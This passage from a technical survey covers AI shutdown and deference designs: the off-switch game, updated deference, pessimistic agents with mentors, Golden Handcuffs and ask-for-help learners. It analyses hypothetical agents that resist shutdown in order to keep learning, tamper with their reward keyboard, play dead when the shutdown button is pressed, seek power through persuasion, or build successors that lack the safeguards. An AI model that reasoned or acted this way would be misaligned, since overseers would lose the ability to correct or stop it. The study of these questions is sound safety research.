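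Designers cannot solve the problem by keeping the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the game's expected value is highest when the robot's uncertainty matches the correct Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty strengthens the incentive to wait but reduces the value the robot produces, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

### Staying on in order to learn

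In the hotel example there is only one action, so if Alice would hate the hotel, the agent loses nothing by switching off. An agent with many possible actions has more to lose, because it might have found a better one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument about "updated deference" starts from this difference. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* presents the argument using an AI that has three candidates for its true utility function, where no single outcome is nearly the best on all three.

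The AI has begun to pursue the first candidate when it sees its programmers approaching the shutdown button. It believes that their behaviour tracks the true goal, so it concludes that the first candidate is wrong and divides its credence equally between the other two. Suppose that pursuing the true goal is worth 1, pursuing the wrong one is worth 0, and the best compromise between the two remaining goals is worth 0.6 whichever is true. Humans left to themselves would achieve 0.7, because they would pursue the right goal less skilfully than the AI could. If the AI had to choose now, it would shut down, since 0.7 is more than both the 0.6 from the compromise and the 0.5 it could expect from a guess.

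Arbital then adds the option of avoiding shutdown, gathering more evidence about the goal, and pursuing whichever goal the evidence supports. If people behave differently depending on which goal is true, the AI could become nearly certain of its goal by watching them for long enough, and it could then do better than the humans would. It can predict this before seeing any of the evidence, so it already has a reason to stay on. In the invented example, it would prefer to stay on if it expected the evidence to identify the right goal more than 70% of the time.

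This is consistent with the rule that an agent cannot expect evidence to move its credence in a particular direction. The argument requires only that the AI can predict it will end up more certain, which it can do without predicting which goal the evidence will favour.

Making the AI believe that it can never learn its goal by observation might block the argument, but Arbital replies that this would also remove the AI's reason to defer. The AI was willing to defer because it expected humans to act differently depending on whether the second or the third goal was true, and if they do, it can learn from how they act. If humans would instead act much the same under either goal, and this would serve both goals fairly well, a capable AI could probably find an action that served both even better, and would not need the humans. Uncertainty that no observation could reduce does not help either, because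 the AI would average over it and behave as if it had a fixed goal.

The dilemma is persuasive, but it leaves out the possibility that human behaviour depends on the true goal in ways the AI has no chance to observe. People may work out what they want only after the shutdown, or may stop behaving candidly around a machine that has just disabled its off switch. An AI that expected its resistance to spoil the evidence would have less to gain from resisting.

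The argument gives the AI a reason to keep running, but not a reason to stop asking. Rob can know that it will eventually learn Alice's tastes without knowing whether to book tonight, and asking her may still be the easiest way to find out.

### What the argument shows

Defenders of building AI systems with uncertain goals reply that if the AI in this story is right about the shutdown, staying on would serve people's goals better, and it is hard to see its resistance as a failure. If it is wrong, the fault lies in its beliefs. Its prior may have given the true goal no probability, or it may misjudge what people would do without it. On this view, the problem of updated deference comes down to choosing a good prior and keeping a capable system's beliefs accurate.

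The value the AI places on shutdown also matters. People who shut down a faulty system are much more likely to repair and restart it than to carry on unaided. If the repaired system would achieve 0.95, the original would need evidence more than 95% reliable before it had a reason to resist.

These replies weaken the argument as an objection to goal uncertainty in general, but its main lesson for safety still holds. Uncertainty about the goal does not keep an agent correctable once it has absorbed all the evidence it can get. Its designers still need a learning procedure that would reach the right answer with unlimited data. An off switch is appealing partly because it might protect people if nobody finds such a procedure, and goal uncertainty cannot provide that protection. Greater intelligence will not necessarily help, because it corrects an agent's factual mistakes but not a mistaken rule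 about what counts as evidence for its goal.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a plain-language account of the dispute, uses the example of an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but is not quite sure what that colour is. The AI has good reason to gather evidence about colours, and may ask people about them, but it would not treat any answer as a reason to reconsider the paperclips.

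Neth reaches the same difficulty by considering misleading answers. The off-switch game was attractive because it seemed that the robot would always check with the human, so designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly. If answers can mislead, whether the robot checks depends on its prior over those preferences, and a good prior is presumably as hard to write down as a good reward function.

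Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic because a shutdown request is evidence. When a person urgently asks an agent to stop, the agent should become more confident that continuing would be disastrous, and many agents would then prefer to shut down. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects agents to resist after a clear warning has to explain why those agents would be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them.

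In the invented example, if staying on carried just a 3% risk of a catastrophe worth −10, that risk would outweigh the benefit of perfect evidence. Thorstad's point seems right for agents whose continued operation is itself dangerous, but it is weaker when the danger lies in one particular plan. An agent could then take the warning seriously, drop the plan at once, and still prefer to stay on and watch.

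### When the human knows less than the agent

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant about the action. Garber and colleagues drop that assumption. In their version, the human and the AI each see part of the situation and have the same payoff, and the AI may still act, switch itself off or wait for approval.

In the paper's main example, the AI wants to run code that deletes files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the AI knows which version the code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

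| Payoff from running the code | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the AI runs older code without asking and waits only when the code is newer. Older code loses at most 1 unit, and the human still blocks the combination that would lose 5. So even an AI that shares the goal of a perfectly rational human should sometimes act without asking her.

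Two extreme cases are simple. If the AI's observations add nothing to what the human knows, it can always defer without loss. If the human's observations add nothing to what the AI knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues show that giving the human better information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always waits when the human sees only the first digit of the version number, and the average payoff is 1. When she sees the full number, always waiting would yield 7/6, but the best pair of policies yields 4/3, and under it the AI runs one of the two types of code without asking.

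This happens because the AI also communicates by waiting. If it waits only when it sees one type of code, a human who understands its policy can infer the type. Giving her better information can change what is most useful for the AI to communicate, and it may then wait in fewer situations. Taking information away from the AI can also make it defer less.

Letting the AI and the human communicate does not always solve the problem. If the AI can report everything it has seen, there is an optimal arrangement in which it always defers. If the human can report everything, there is one in which the AI never defers, because the human's reports act as another private source. Between these extremes, adding one message to those the AI can send may change its behavior from always deferring to almost never deferring. These are existence results built from chosen examples, so they do not show how often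 extra information would backfire in practice.

When the human and the AI coordinate perfectly, more information never lowers their best joint payoff. That guarantee fails if the human ignores what she could infer from the AI's waiting and judges each proposal only by what she sees herself. More information for the AI still never lowers the payoff, but more information for the human sometimes does, because she may use it in a way that fits badly with what the AI knows. Garber and colleagues conclude that the AI could then have an incentive to give her a less informative view.

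A human who does not treat a question as a warning can also stop the AI from learning about her. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The grab is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to fail. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is failing, but the operator cannot see this. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, which gives the grab an expected value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let it go ahead even if the robot asked. Because asking carries a penalty of 100 and would not change her decision, the robot does not ask, and the stack falls.

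The robot is also unsure what the operator values. It assigns a probability of 0.5 that she would want to stop a hazardous grab, and in Tong's model it learns about this mainly from her overrides. She can override the robot only after it asks. As long as she would approve anyway, the robot has no reason to ask, and its estimate stays at 0.5 through any number of accidents. Her preferences affect her behaviour, as the argument about updated deference requires, but the robot cannot observe the effect if it acts without asking.

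Tong describes two ways out. The operator may see enough accidents to become wary and start overriding the robot, so asking would be worthwhile again. Or the robot can ask whenever it knows of a hazard, even though she will ignore the first request, so that she learns what its requests mean and responds to later ones. If the robot values each round at 90% of the one before, this policy does better than never asking as long as the robot's credence that she would want to stop the grab is above about 0.13.

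## A worst-case planner with a mentor: Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

The robot in the off-switch game asks a human because it expects to gain by asking. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent can also defer to a human, its mentor, but a fixed rule determines when the mentor takes over. The agent can have a reason to hasten or delay the handover only if its plans take that rule into account.

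The pessimistic agent has a mentor because exploration is dangerous. An agent that never tries unfamiliar actions can miss good ones. But Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) showed in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. The pessimistic agent gives up that guarantee, leaves exploration to the mentor, and aims only to do at least as well as the mentor in the long run.

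### How the agent decides

After each action the agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It starts with credences over a countable collection of world models, which must include the true one. A model's predictions may depend on the whole history, so a model can describe an environment that changes over time, or one that punishes an action only the first time the agent takes it. The agent updates by Bayes' rule, and β sets the size of its plausible set, as described earlier.

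The agent then values policies. A policy is a complete plan that gives an action for every history that might unfold, so it can include running a test and responding to the result. Its value in a world model is

V = (1 − γ) × expected total of (reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after + …),

where γ is a discount factor below 1, and multiplying by 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. The agent picks a policy by the worst-case rule. Call that policy's lowest value across the plausible set Y.

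Next the agent decides whether to follow this policy or defer to the mentor. It also holds credences about which policy the mentor follows, and updates them whenever the mentor acts. It draws one mentor policy and one world model at random, each with a probability equal to its credence, and computes X, the value of following that mentor policy in that world. Then it draws a positive random number Z. The agent defers if X is greater than Y + Z or if Y is zero, meaning that each policy earns nothing in at least one plausible model. The designers commit to never giving a reward below some small positive minimum, so Y cannot stay at zero.

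Disagreement among the models leads to deference by lowering Y, though the rule doesn't measure disagreement itself. If the plausible models agreed on the value of every policy, the agent's best policy would be at least as good as the mentor's in each of them, and X could exceed Y only if the agent drew a model from outside the set. Suppose instead that going left gives a reward of 1 in one plausible model and 0 in the other, going right does the reverse, and a cautious action gives 0.5 in both. Then Y is 0.5. If the agent is sure that the mentor knows which way to go, X is 1. With Z spread evenly between 0 and 2, as in Cohen and Hutter's example, the agent defers with probability 0.25. If the cautious action gave 0.9, the models would disagree just as much about left and right, but the agent would defer with probability only 0.05. With no cautious action, Y would be 0 and the agent would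 certainly defer.

The comparison also favours the mentor, because the agent evaluates the mentor in a single sampled world but its own plan in the worst world it considers plausible. The more its models disagree about the plan's value, the stronger this bias towards deferring becomes.

### What Cohen and Hutter prove

The performance results rest on a lemma about the plausible set. With probability 1, the predictions of every model in the set eventually come arbitrarily close to the truth about what will happen under the agent's actual behaviour. Any model either converges on the true model's predictions or loses its credence. Credence also cannot keep shifting to new models forever, because the limits of all the credences add up to 1. After some point, the plausible set therefore contains only models from a finite group that all converge on the truth. The lemma covers only what the agent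 and mentor actually do, so two models that differ about an action neither takes can both keep their credence indefinitely.

From this Cohen and Hutter show that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's. They argue by contradiction. Suppose the mentor's policy were better by a fixed margin at infinitely many moments. The agent's credence in the true world and the true mentor policy never shrinks to zero, so at each of those moments it would have at least some fixed probability of drawing that pair and deferring. By deferring repeatedly, the agent would see what the mentor's next k actions lead to, and the plausible models would all come to predict it correctly. The agent could then take those k actions itself, and it would if they led to more reward, since it chooses the best worst case. Any remaining advantage for the mentor would have to come from rewards more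 than k steps away. But k can be arbitrarily large, and discounting shrinks such distant rewards towards zero, so the margin cannot stay fixed.

The probability of deferring falls to zero for a related reason. Z is always positive, so the agent defers only when a sampled mentor value exceeds Y by some margin, and no pair of mentor policy and world model can keep producing such values while retaining its credence. Z must also sometimes be tiny, or the agent could overlook a small but lasting advantage in the mentor's policy. Neither result includes a rate, so we can't tell from them how long the agent will need its mentor.

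The safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Take any such event E, and imagine a double of the true world that is identical until E happens and pays zero reward forever afterwards. Until E happens, the true model and its double make the same predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio of their credences. If β is high enough, the plausible set cannot reach its quota without the double. Any action that would cause E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent takes a different action, or defers if it has none. Cohen and Hutter show that the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

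(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the initial credence in the true model, and c is the initial credence in the double divided by w. The mentor may still cause E.

The designers do not have to be able to define E as long as they choose a collection of models rich enough to include its double. Cohen and Hutter do this by including every model that a program can run within some limit on time and memory. The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the bound at 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long initial period, which would raise the credence in the true model. If that credence reached 0.5, a β of 0.999995 would be enough. In a plain-language account of the design, Cohen acknowledges that the agent may not be very useful when it is pessimistic enough for people to be confident in its safety, and that its calculations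 are intractable.

A sufficiently pessimistic agent will therefore probably never take an action that the mentor would never take, provided a program within the chosen limits can recognise such actions. But the agent need not copy the mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. Whatever the value of β, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. By the same reasoning, an agent could run a test more often than its mentor does, but if the mentor would never run the test, a pessimistic enough agent probably wouldn't either.

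### Change is useless

Cohen and Hutter also draw a corollary titled "Change is useless". They call an event possibly instrumentally useful if, in some future history, the agent causes it and the agent's policy still has a value above zero at that point. When the agent computes worst-case values, no covered unprecedented event meets this condition, with at least the probability given by the safety bound.

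Cohen and Hutter call the result fairly trivial because it follows directly from the argument about the double, but it bears on a common worry about advanced agents. Acquiring resources and escaping interference help with almost any goal, so agents with many different goals have reason to do them. For the pessimistic agent, doing either in an unprecedented way has no value as a means, because the plausible set contains a model in which nothing that comes afterwards has any value.

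Information is also a means, so the agent assigns no value to what it might learn if the only way to learn it is to do something unprecedented. The corollary does not apply to events that have already happened. It also does not distinguish harmful changes from helpful ones, so an agent that could prevent a disaster only by doing something new would see no value in doing it.

### Which tests the agent would run

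An invented example with three models shows how this affects experiments. In the *left* model, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0. In the *right* model, these rewards are reversed. The *trap* model is the same as the left model, except that one available test leads to zero reward forever. In the other two models, the test reduces reward by 0.1 and reveals which direction is rewarded. The cautious action again gives 0.5 in every model. The agent's credences are 0.5 in left, 0.45 in right and 0.05 in trap.

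| | Left model | Right model | Trap model | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Go right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Act cautiously | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Test, then go the way it shows | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.855 |

An expected-value maximizer runs the test, which has an expected value of 0.855. With β at 0.9, the pessimistic agent runs it too. The left and right models together hold 0.95 of the credence, so the plausible set excludes the trap model. The test's worst case is then 0.9, compared with 0.5 for acting cautiously. With β at 0.96, the set includes the trap model, so the test's worst case is 0 and the agent acts cautiously.

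More pessimism can also lead to more testing. With β below 0.5, the plausible set contains only the left model, in which going left yields 1 for certain, so the agent goes left without testing. It tests only when β is at least 0.5 and below 0.95, when it considers the disagreement about direction but ignores the trap.

Pessimism therefore blocks only the experiments that some plausible model predicts would be disastrous. How many it blocks depends on the collection of models. The trap model is the left model's double for the event "someone runs the test". In the rich collections that Cohen and Hutter have in mind, every new kind of action that a suitable program can recognise has a double like this. At a high enough β, the agent would refuse nearly every experiment without a precedent. It could not rule out the trap model by gathering other evidence, because the left and trap models make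 the same predictions about everything else.

The mentor can rule out the trap model by running the test once. World models predict from the actions taken, regardless of who chose them, so if the rewards continue, the trap model loses all its credence. Other trap models remain, such as one in which disaster follows the second test, or any test on a Tuesday. These take longer to describe, so a prior that favours simple models gives them less credence.

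*Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later post, describes a version that engineers could try to train. An adversary learns a world model that predicts low rewards while fitting the recorded data almost as well as the best model does. The agent then trains inside the adversary's model. If the adversary can find a plausible bad outcome for every action, the agent cannot act at all until engineers add data showing that some courses of action turned out fine. The post also proposes being pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether the agent is lying, so that the agent can ignore unrelated, far-fetched dangers. The agent can try new actions in training, but only inside the adversary's model, so these trials yield no new evidence about the world.

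### Trying out tampering

Designers would want an agent to refuse to experiment with tampering with its own reward. Cohen and Hutter imagine an operator who watches an agent and types its rewards on a keyboard. The agent may come to hold two models, one in which reward depends on how satisfied the operator is, and one in which it depends on whatever number someone enters at the keyboard. Both models fit as long as the operator types honestly. According to Cohen and Hutter, an ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which model was right and change its strategy accordingly. A pessimistic agent with both models in its plausible set would not, because it would assign tampering no more value than tampering has in the satisfaction model, which is presumably small.

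Suppose honest work is worth 0.7 in both models. Trying the keyboard, and continuing only if it increases reward, is worth 1 in the keyboard model and 0.6 in the satisfaction model, where the operators resent the attempt. If the two models are equally credible, the experiment has an expected value of 0.8, so an expected-value maximizer tries it. The experiment's worst case is 0.6, which is below 0.7, so the pessimist keeps working honestly. In the left-and-right example, the test helped in both plausible models and therefore raised the worst case. Here honest work is already the best policy in the satisfaction model, so an experiment can only lower the agent's value there.

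The argument depends on the two models agreeing on the value of honest work. If the keyboard model assigned it only 0.5, honest work would have a worst case of 0.5, below the experiment's 0.6, and the pessimist would tamper as well. Experience should rule this out in time, since both models have to predict the rewards that honest work brings. The argument also requires the satisfaction model to stay in the plausible set. Cohen's intuition is that keeping it there takes much less pessimism than the formal safety result does.

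Cohen and Hutter present this argument as informal and do not claim to have settled the matter. In the spirit of pessimism, they recommend taking the worrying half, about the Bayesian agent, more seriously than the reassuring half. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) later strengthened the worrying half in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, arguing that no observation can refute the hypothesis that the operators were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself. If they are right, a pessimist cannot count on more evidence to eliminate the keyboard model and has to rely on the other model staying plausible.

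### Whether the agent plans around its own gate

By definition, the agent ignores future deferrals when it plans. It computes a policy's value as if that policy will choose every action from now on, even though the mentor's policy will sometimes replace its own. The agent therefore gives no weight to the prospect of deferring less or more, and it values a test exactly as much as a worst-case planner without a mentor would.

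The pessimistic agent differs from the gated agent in the earlier example, which had two models, a free 80% test and a mentor worth 0.6. The gated agent took the gate into account when maximizing expected payoff. At a credence of 0.92 it avoided the test, because a negative result would have put the mentor in charge. At the same credence, a pessimistic agent with β at 0.9 has only the favoured model in its plausible set, so it expects a payoff of 1 with or without the test and is indifferent. A negative result would bring the other model back, reduce the worst case to 0 and hand control to the mentor, but the agent does not account for this when it plans. At a credence of 0.8, the pessimistic agent runs the test, as the gated agent did, but for a different reason. Both models are in its set, so either action alone has a worst case of 0, while acting on the test result has a worst case of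 0.8.

When it plans, the agent also ignores how its plausible set will change, so it can end up testing more than it planned to. In the example with the left and right models, with β at 0.9 and the trap model outside the set, suppose that each test is only 80% accurate and still takes 0.1 off the reward. Testing once and following the result is worth 0.7 in both models, so the agent tests. If the result favours left, the agent's credence in the left model rises only to about 0.82. Both models are still plausible, and going left still has a worst case of 0. The agent therefore abandons its plan and tests again, because it still values one more test at 0.7. If it never defers in the meantime, it continues until one direction leads by two results, which takes 2.9 tests on average and leaves it with about 0.65. The agent never plans to remove its doubts so that it can act, though from outside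 it appears to be doing so.

Implementing the agent from the algorithm in Cohen and Hutter's appendix could produce the opposite behaviour. The definition picks a whole policy and then finds the single model in which that policy does worst. The algorithm instead works backwards from possible futures and chooses the worst model again at every step, always from today's plausible set. Suppose the test is 99% accurate. By the definition, testing and following the result is worth 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89. In the algorithm, even after an imagined result favouring left, the model favouring right still sets the value of going left at 0. The best remaining choice is the cautious action, so testing is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and the agent declines. Even a free test would gain it nothing if the test only distinguished between the plausible models. Some worst-case rules reject even free evidence. Cohen and Hutter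 offer the algorithm as a close approximation to the agent, but the two behave differently in experiments like this one. With X at 1 and Z spread evenly between 0 and 2, the algorithm also raises the probability of deferring from 5.5% to 25%.

When the agent does not plan to end its deference, much of the evidence that ends it comes from the mentor. In the three-model example with β at 0.96, the agent refuses the test. Suppose the same decision keeps coming up and the agent plans one round at a time. If it is sure that the mentor knows the right direction, it defers in a quarter of the rounds. The first time it defers, it learns from the mentor's choice and the reward that follows which direction is rewarded. From then on the agent goes that way itself, with a worst case of 1, and has no more reason to defer. If the mentor runs the test instead, the result also eliminates the trap model.

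The outcome is different if the mentor is cautious and always takes the action worth 0.5. Once the agent has learned this, X equals Y and the agent stops deferring. It then takes the cautious action by itself every round and never finds out whether left or right is rewarded. This is consistent with all the theorems, since the agent matches its mentor and the plausible models agree about everything that happens. So an agent with this design can stop deferring while its models still disagree about left and right.

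### A later design

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the plausible set with ordinary expected-value planning. Real rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, trying anything new could gain it little and lose it a lot. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random, less and less often but for longer each time, which provides evidence on a schedule that the agent's beliefs can't affect.

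If the trap model in the three-model example instead predicts a reward of −L forever after the test, the test's expected value becomes 0.855 − 0.05L. Going left is worth 0.55, so the agent refuses the test once L is above 6.1. In this calculation the trap model always counts, in proportion to its credence and to L, whereas with a plausible set it counts fully or not at all, depending on β.

Ebtekar and Cohen's safety result also applies to repetitions. If the agent's own policy causes an event for the nth time, n × log²(n + 1) must be greater than L × 2^(−K − C), where K is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant. So if an experiment is simple to describe and L is large, mentors would have to run it several times before the agent could run it unaided. Unlike the 2020 bound, this one does not depend on the complexity of the environment. Ebtekar and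 Cohen also prove a rate of learning, which the earlier design lacked. Over the first T steps, the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows no faster than roughly T^(2/3).

This agent, too, plans as if it would never yield to a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen compare it to an agent that plans as if its shutdown button did nothing. Such an agent would not spend resources protecting the button. But it might learn that its operator expects the button to work and would scrap a machine that ignored it. It could then decide to play dead when someone pressed the button. Because playing dead risks lower rewards, the agent might try to protect itself through persuasion or power. A pessimistic agent could acquire a similar motive if its operators cut its rewards after periods of deference, since its world models could learn to predict the cuts. It would then have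 a reason to avoid situations that lead to deference, even though it plans as if it would never defer.

Ebtekar and Cohen expect their design to be more robust than the one with the button, because an internal trigger brings in a mentor, who can redirect the agent or shut it down when something unexpected goes wrong. They leave open the problem that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who then took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

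## Learners that ask for help: when questions are the only evidence

The pessimistic agent updates its world models on everything that happens, whether it or its mentor chose the action. Some other designs learn only from what a mentor does when they ask for help. Asking gives the mentor control and is also these learners' only source of evidence, so they must defer to learn enough to stop deferring. A learner that planned ahead might therefore ask more now to ask less later, or avoid situations that force it to ask, but the best-studied learners of this kind do not plan their questions.

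### Imitating by lowest probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a learner that tries to act as a human demonstrator would. Its hypotheses are models of the demonstrator, each of which gives the probability of every action after any history. The environment never resets, so the learner cannot undo a mistake by starting again.

At each step, the learner gives each action the lowest probability that any demonstrator model in its plausible set assigns to it. These probabilities add up to 1 or less, and the learner asks for help with the remaining probability. When it asks, the demonstrator chooses the action.

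Suppose there are two actions and two plausible models. One model gives the actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives 0.4 and 0.6. The learner takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, 0.4 for the first and 0.3 for the second, and asks for help the remaining 30% of the time. This matches the difference between the models, which is 0.3 on each action. The learner asks only because the models disagree, so if both gave 0.5 and 0.5, it would never ask, even though it could not predict what the demonstrator would do next.

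If the second model is true, the learner takes the first action with probability 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.52, compared with the demonstrator's 0.4. This error has a limit, because as long as the true model is in the plausible set, the learner never chooses an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would, so it never chooses one the demonstrator would never take.

To form the plausible set, the learner ranks the models by credence. It keeps a model if its credence is at least α times the combined credence of that model and all those ranked above it. If the credences are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and α is 0.2, the second model stays because its credence is a third of the first two models' combined 0.9. The third drops out because its credence is only a tenth of the total. A smaller α keeps more models, which leads to more questions.

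Only the demonstrator's choices change the learner's credences. If the two models in the example start with equal credence and the learner acts alone, the credences stay equal. If it asks and the demonstrator takes the first action, its credence in the first model rises to 0.7/1.1, or about 0.64. The learner therefore collects evidence at a rate set by how much its models disagree, on 30% of steps at first and on fewer as the disagreement shrinks.

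Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking falls to zero. They cube that probability at each step and add up the cubes over the learner's unlimited lifetime. The expected total is at most

(number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where w is the initial credence in the true model. The number of questions can still grow forever. A probability that fell as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far, would keep the sum of cubes finite, yet it would produce about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million.

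The chance that the true model ever drops out of the plausible set is at most α/w. If w is 0.001, an α of 0.00001 keeps this chance at or below 1%. But with this α and two actions, the limit on the sum of cubes is about 5 × 10¹⁹, which is too large to be useful in practice. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α³ unfortunate and do not know whether anyone can improve it.

The learner did far better than this in a simulated travel agency. The demonstrator recommended restaurants to three clients, who would quit if the recommendations clearly failed to match their tastes. The learner began with about half a million demonstrator models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked about 487 times per run, and no client quit. No client needed a restaurant on most steps, and the learner asked on about 4% of the steps that called for a decision. The simulation made the task easier by always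 including the true demonstrator among the learner's models.

### Why an imitator has no use for freedom

In the earlier example with a gate and a mentor worth 0.6, a test had value because the agent expected a higher payoff from acting alone. The imitator has no payoff and does not compare possible futures. It asks with whatever probability is left over after a calculation about the present step, so it cannot ask an extra question to be released sooner or skip one to protect its independence. It asks less often over time because the answers remove disagreement among its models, but it gets no reward for this.

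The imitator may still run experiments on the world. If the demonstrator always tests a valve before raising the pressure, the learner will come to test it too. The result will affect the learner's next action, because its models of the demonstrator take the history into account, but it will not change the learner's credences about the demonstrator. Imitation also makes the learner's motives only as safe as the demonstrator's, so a learner that imitated someone who tried to escape supervision would try to escape it too.

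Cohen and colleagues also prove that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, it remains unlikely with the learner in charge. The guarantee is weak for moderately rare events. It also assumes that the environment and the demonstrator respond the same way regardless of who chose the earlier actions, but a person who knows she is answering for a machine might take more or less care than usual. Like the other results, it assumes that the learner's collection of models includes the true demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic.

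### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that asks for help when an input is unfamiliar, rather than when its models disagree. In each round, the learner sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor. The payoff is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding one in every round. Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's. The goal is for both regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. The learner never observes a payoff and learns only from the mentor's answers.

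The learner can apply a mentor's answer to other inputs because of an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Under this assumption, using the mentor's action for one input on another raises the chance of catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two inputs, for some fixed L. For example, a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably calls for the same response as a 3 mm spot.

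This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner whose questions become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. They divide the inputs into many small sections and choose the right action in each independently, so an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, L is 1, and the learner asks 1,000 questions. The learner then has to guess in at least 9,000 unexplored sections. Each wrong guess adds about 1 chance in 40,000 of a catastrophe, but the learner's chance of avoiding a catastrophe in all million rounds is only about 1 in 77,000.

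The learner can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough for ordinary online learning. The algorithm keeps a weighted collection of candidate policies and adjusts the weights by asking the mentor spot-check questions at random. When a candidate policy recommends an action, the learner applies a familiarity test. It searches the inputs where this test previously led it to ask, and if none where the mentor chose that action is close enough to the current input, it asks again. The spot checks keep mistakes rare, and the familiarity test limits the harm from each one.

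*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to settings where actions determine which situations come next. In one of its examples, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and a learner without help cannot tell which is which. Under many earlier definitions, regret depends only on the situations the learner actually reaches, so a learner stuck with low rewards would count as doing as well as possible. The paper's new definition compares the learner with a mentor who started from the same point and followed their own path.

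If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the expected regret and number of questions both grow no faster than roughly

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Both therefore become negligible per step, but perhaps very slowly. Ignoring constants, over a million steps the learner would ask questions on about 3% of them if n is 1 and about 53% if n is 10. The 2024 algorithm had a weaker limit on questions, which gives 10% when n is 1. Plaut and colleagues concede that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect way of measuring how unfamiliar a situation is.

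In both papers, the designers treat regret and the number of questions as separate objectives, but the learner pursues neither. It asks when an input fails the familiarity test and spot-checks at a fixed rate. It asks less often over time because of the answers it has collected. Plaut and colleagues mention combining the two objectives but say it is unclear how to weigh them.

Combining them in the goal of a learner that plans ahead would encourage early questions about situations it expects to meet often and discourage questions about those it expects to meet once. For example, a delivery robot might lose 0.1 for each question and have to ask once before it can use a new road. Each trip is worth 0.8 on the familiar road and 0.85 on the new one. For a single trip, the new road is worth 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75, so the robot avoids it. For three trips, the new road is worth 3 × 0.85 − 0.1 = 2.45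 and the familiar road 2.4, so the robot asks and switches.

### Robots that measure their own doubt

Engineers have built robots on similar lines, using an *ensemble* instead of exact credences. An ensemble is a group of neural networks that learn the same task from different starting points or different samples of the data. The robots use the spread of the networks' recommendations as a measure of doubt.

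In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) train a novice policy on an expert's choices while the two share control. The novice may act only when its average recommendation is close enough to the expert's action (the discrepancy rule) and the spread of its recommendations is small enough (the doubt rule). The expert's choice goes into the training data at every step, even when the novice is in control, so the novice keeps receiving evidence while it acts, though its control affects which situations the expert labels.

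They compared the rules on a simulated pendulum that the novice had to balance. Under the doubt rule, the novice acted mainly near situations that the expert had already labelled. It tended to move the pendulum to the edge of this familiar region, where the expert took over, and it learned from what the expert did there. Nothing rewarded the novice for reaching unfamiliar situations, though its behaviour could look like an attempt to seek them out. Under the discrepancy rule, it also acted in scattered places where its recommendation happened to match the expert's by chance. In a second simulation, with a running robot, the doubt rule produced a better novice for the same loss of performance during training.

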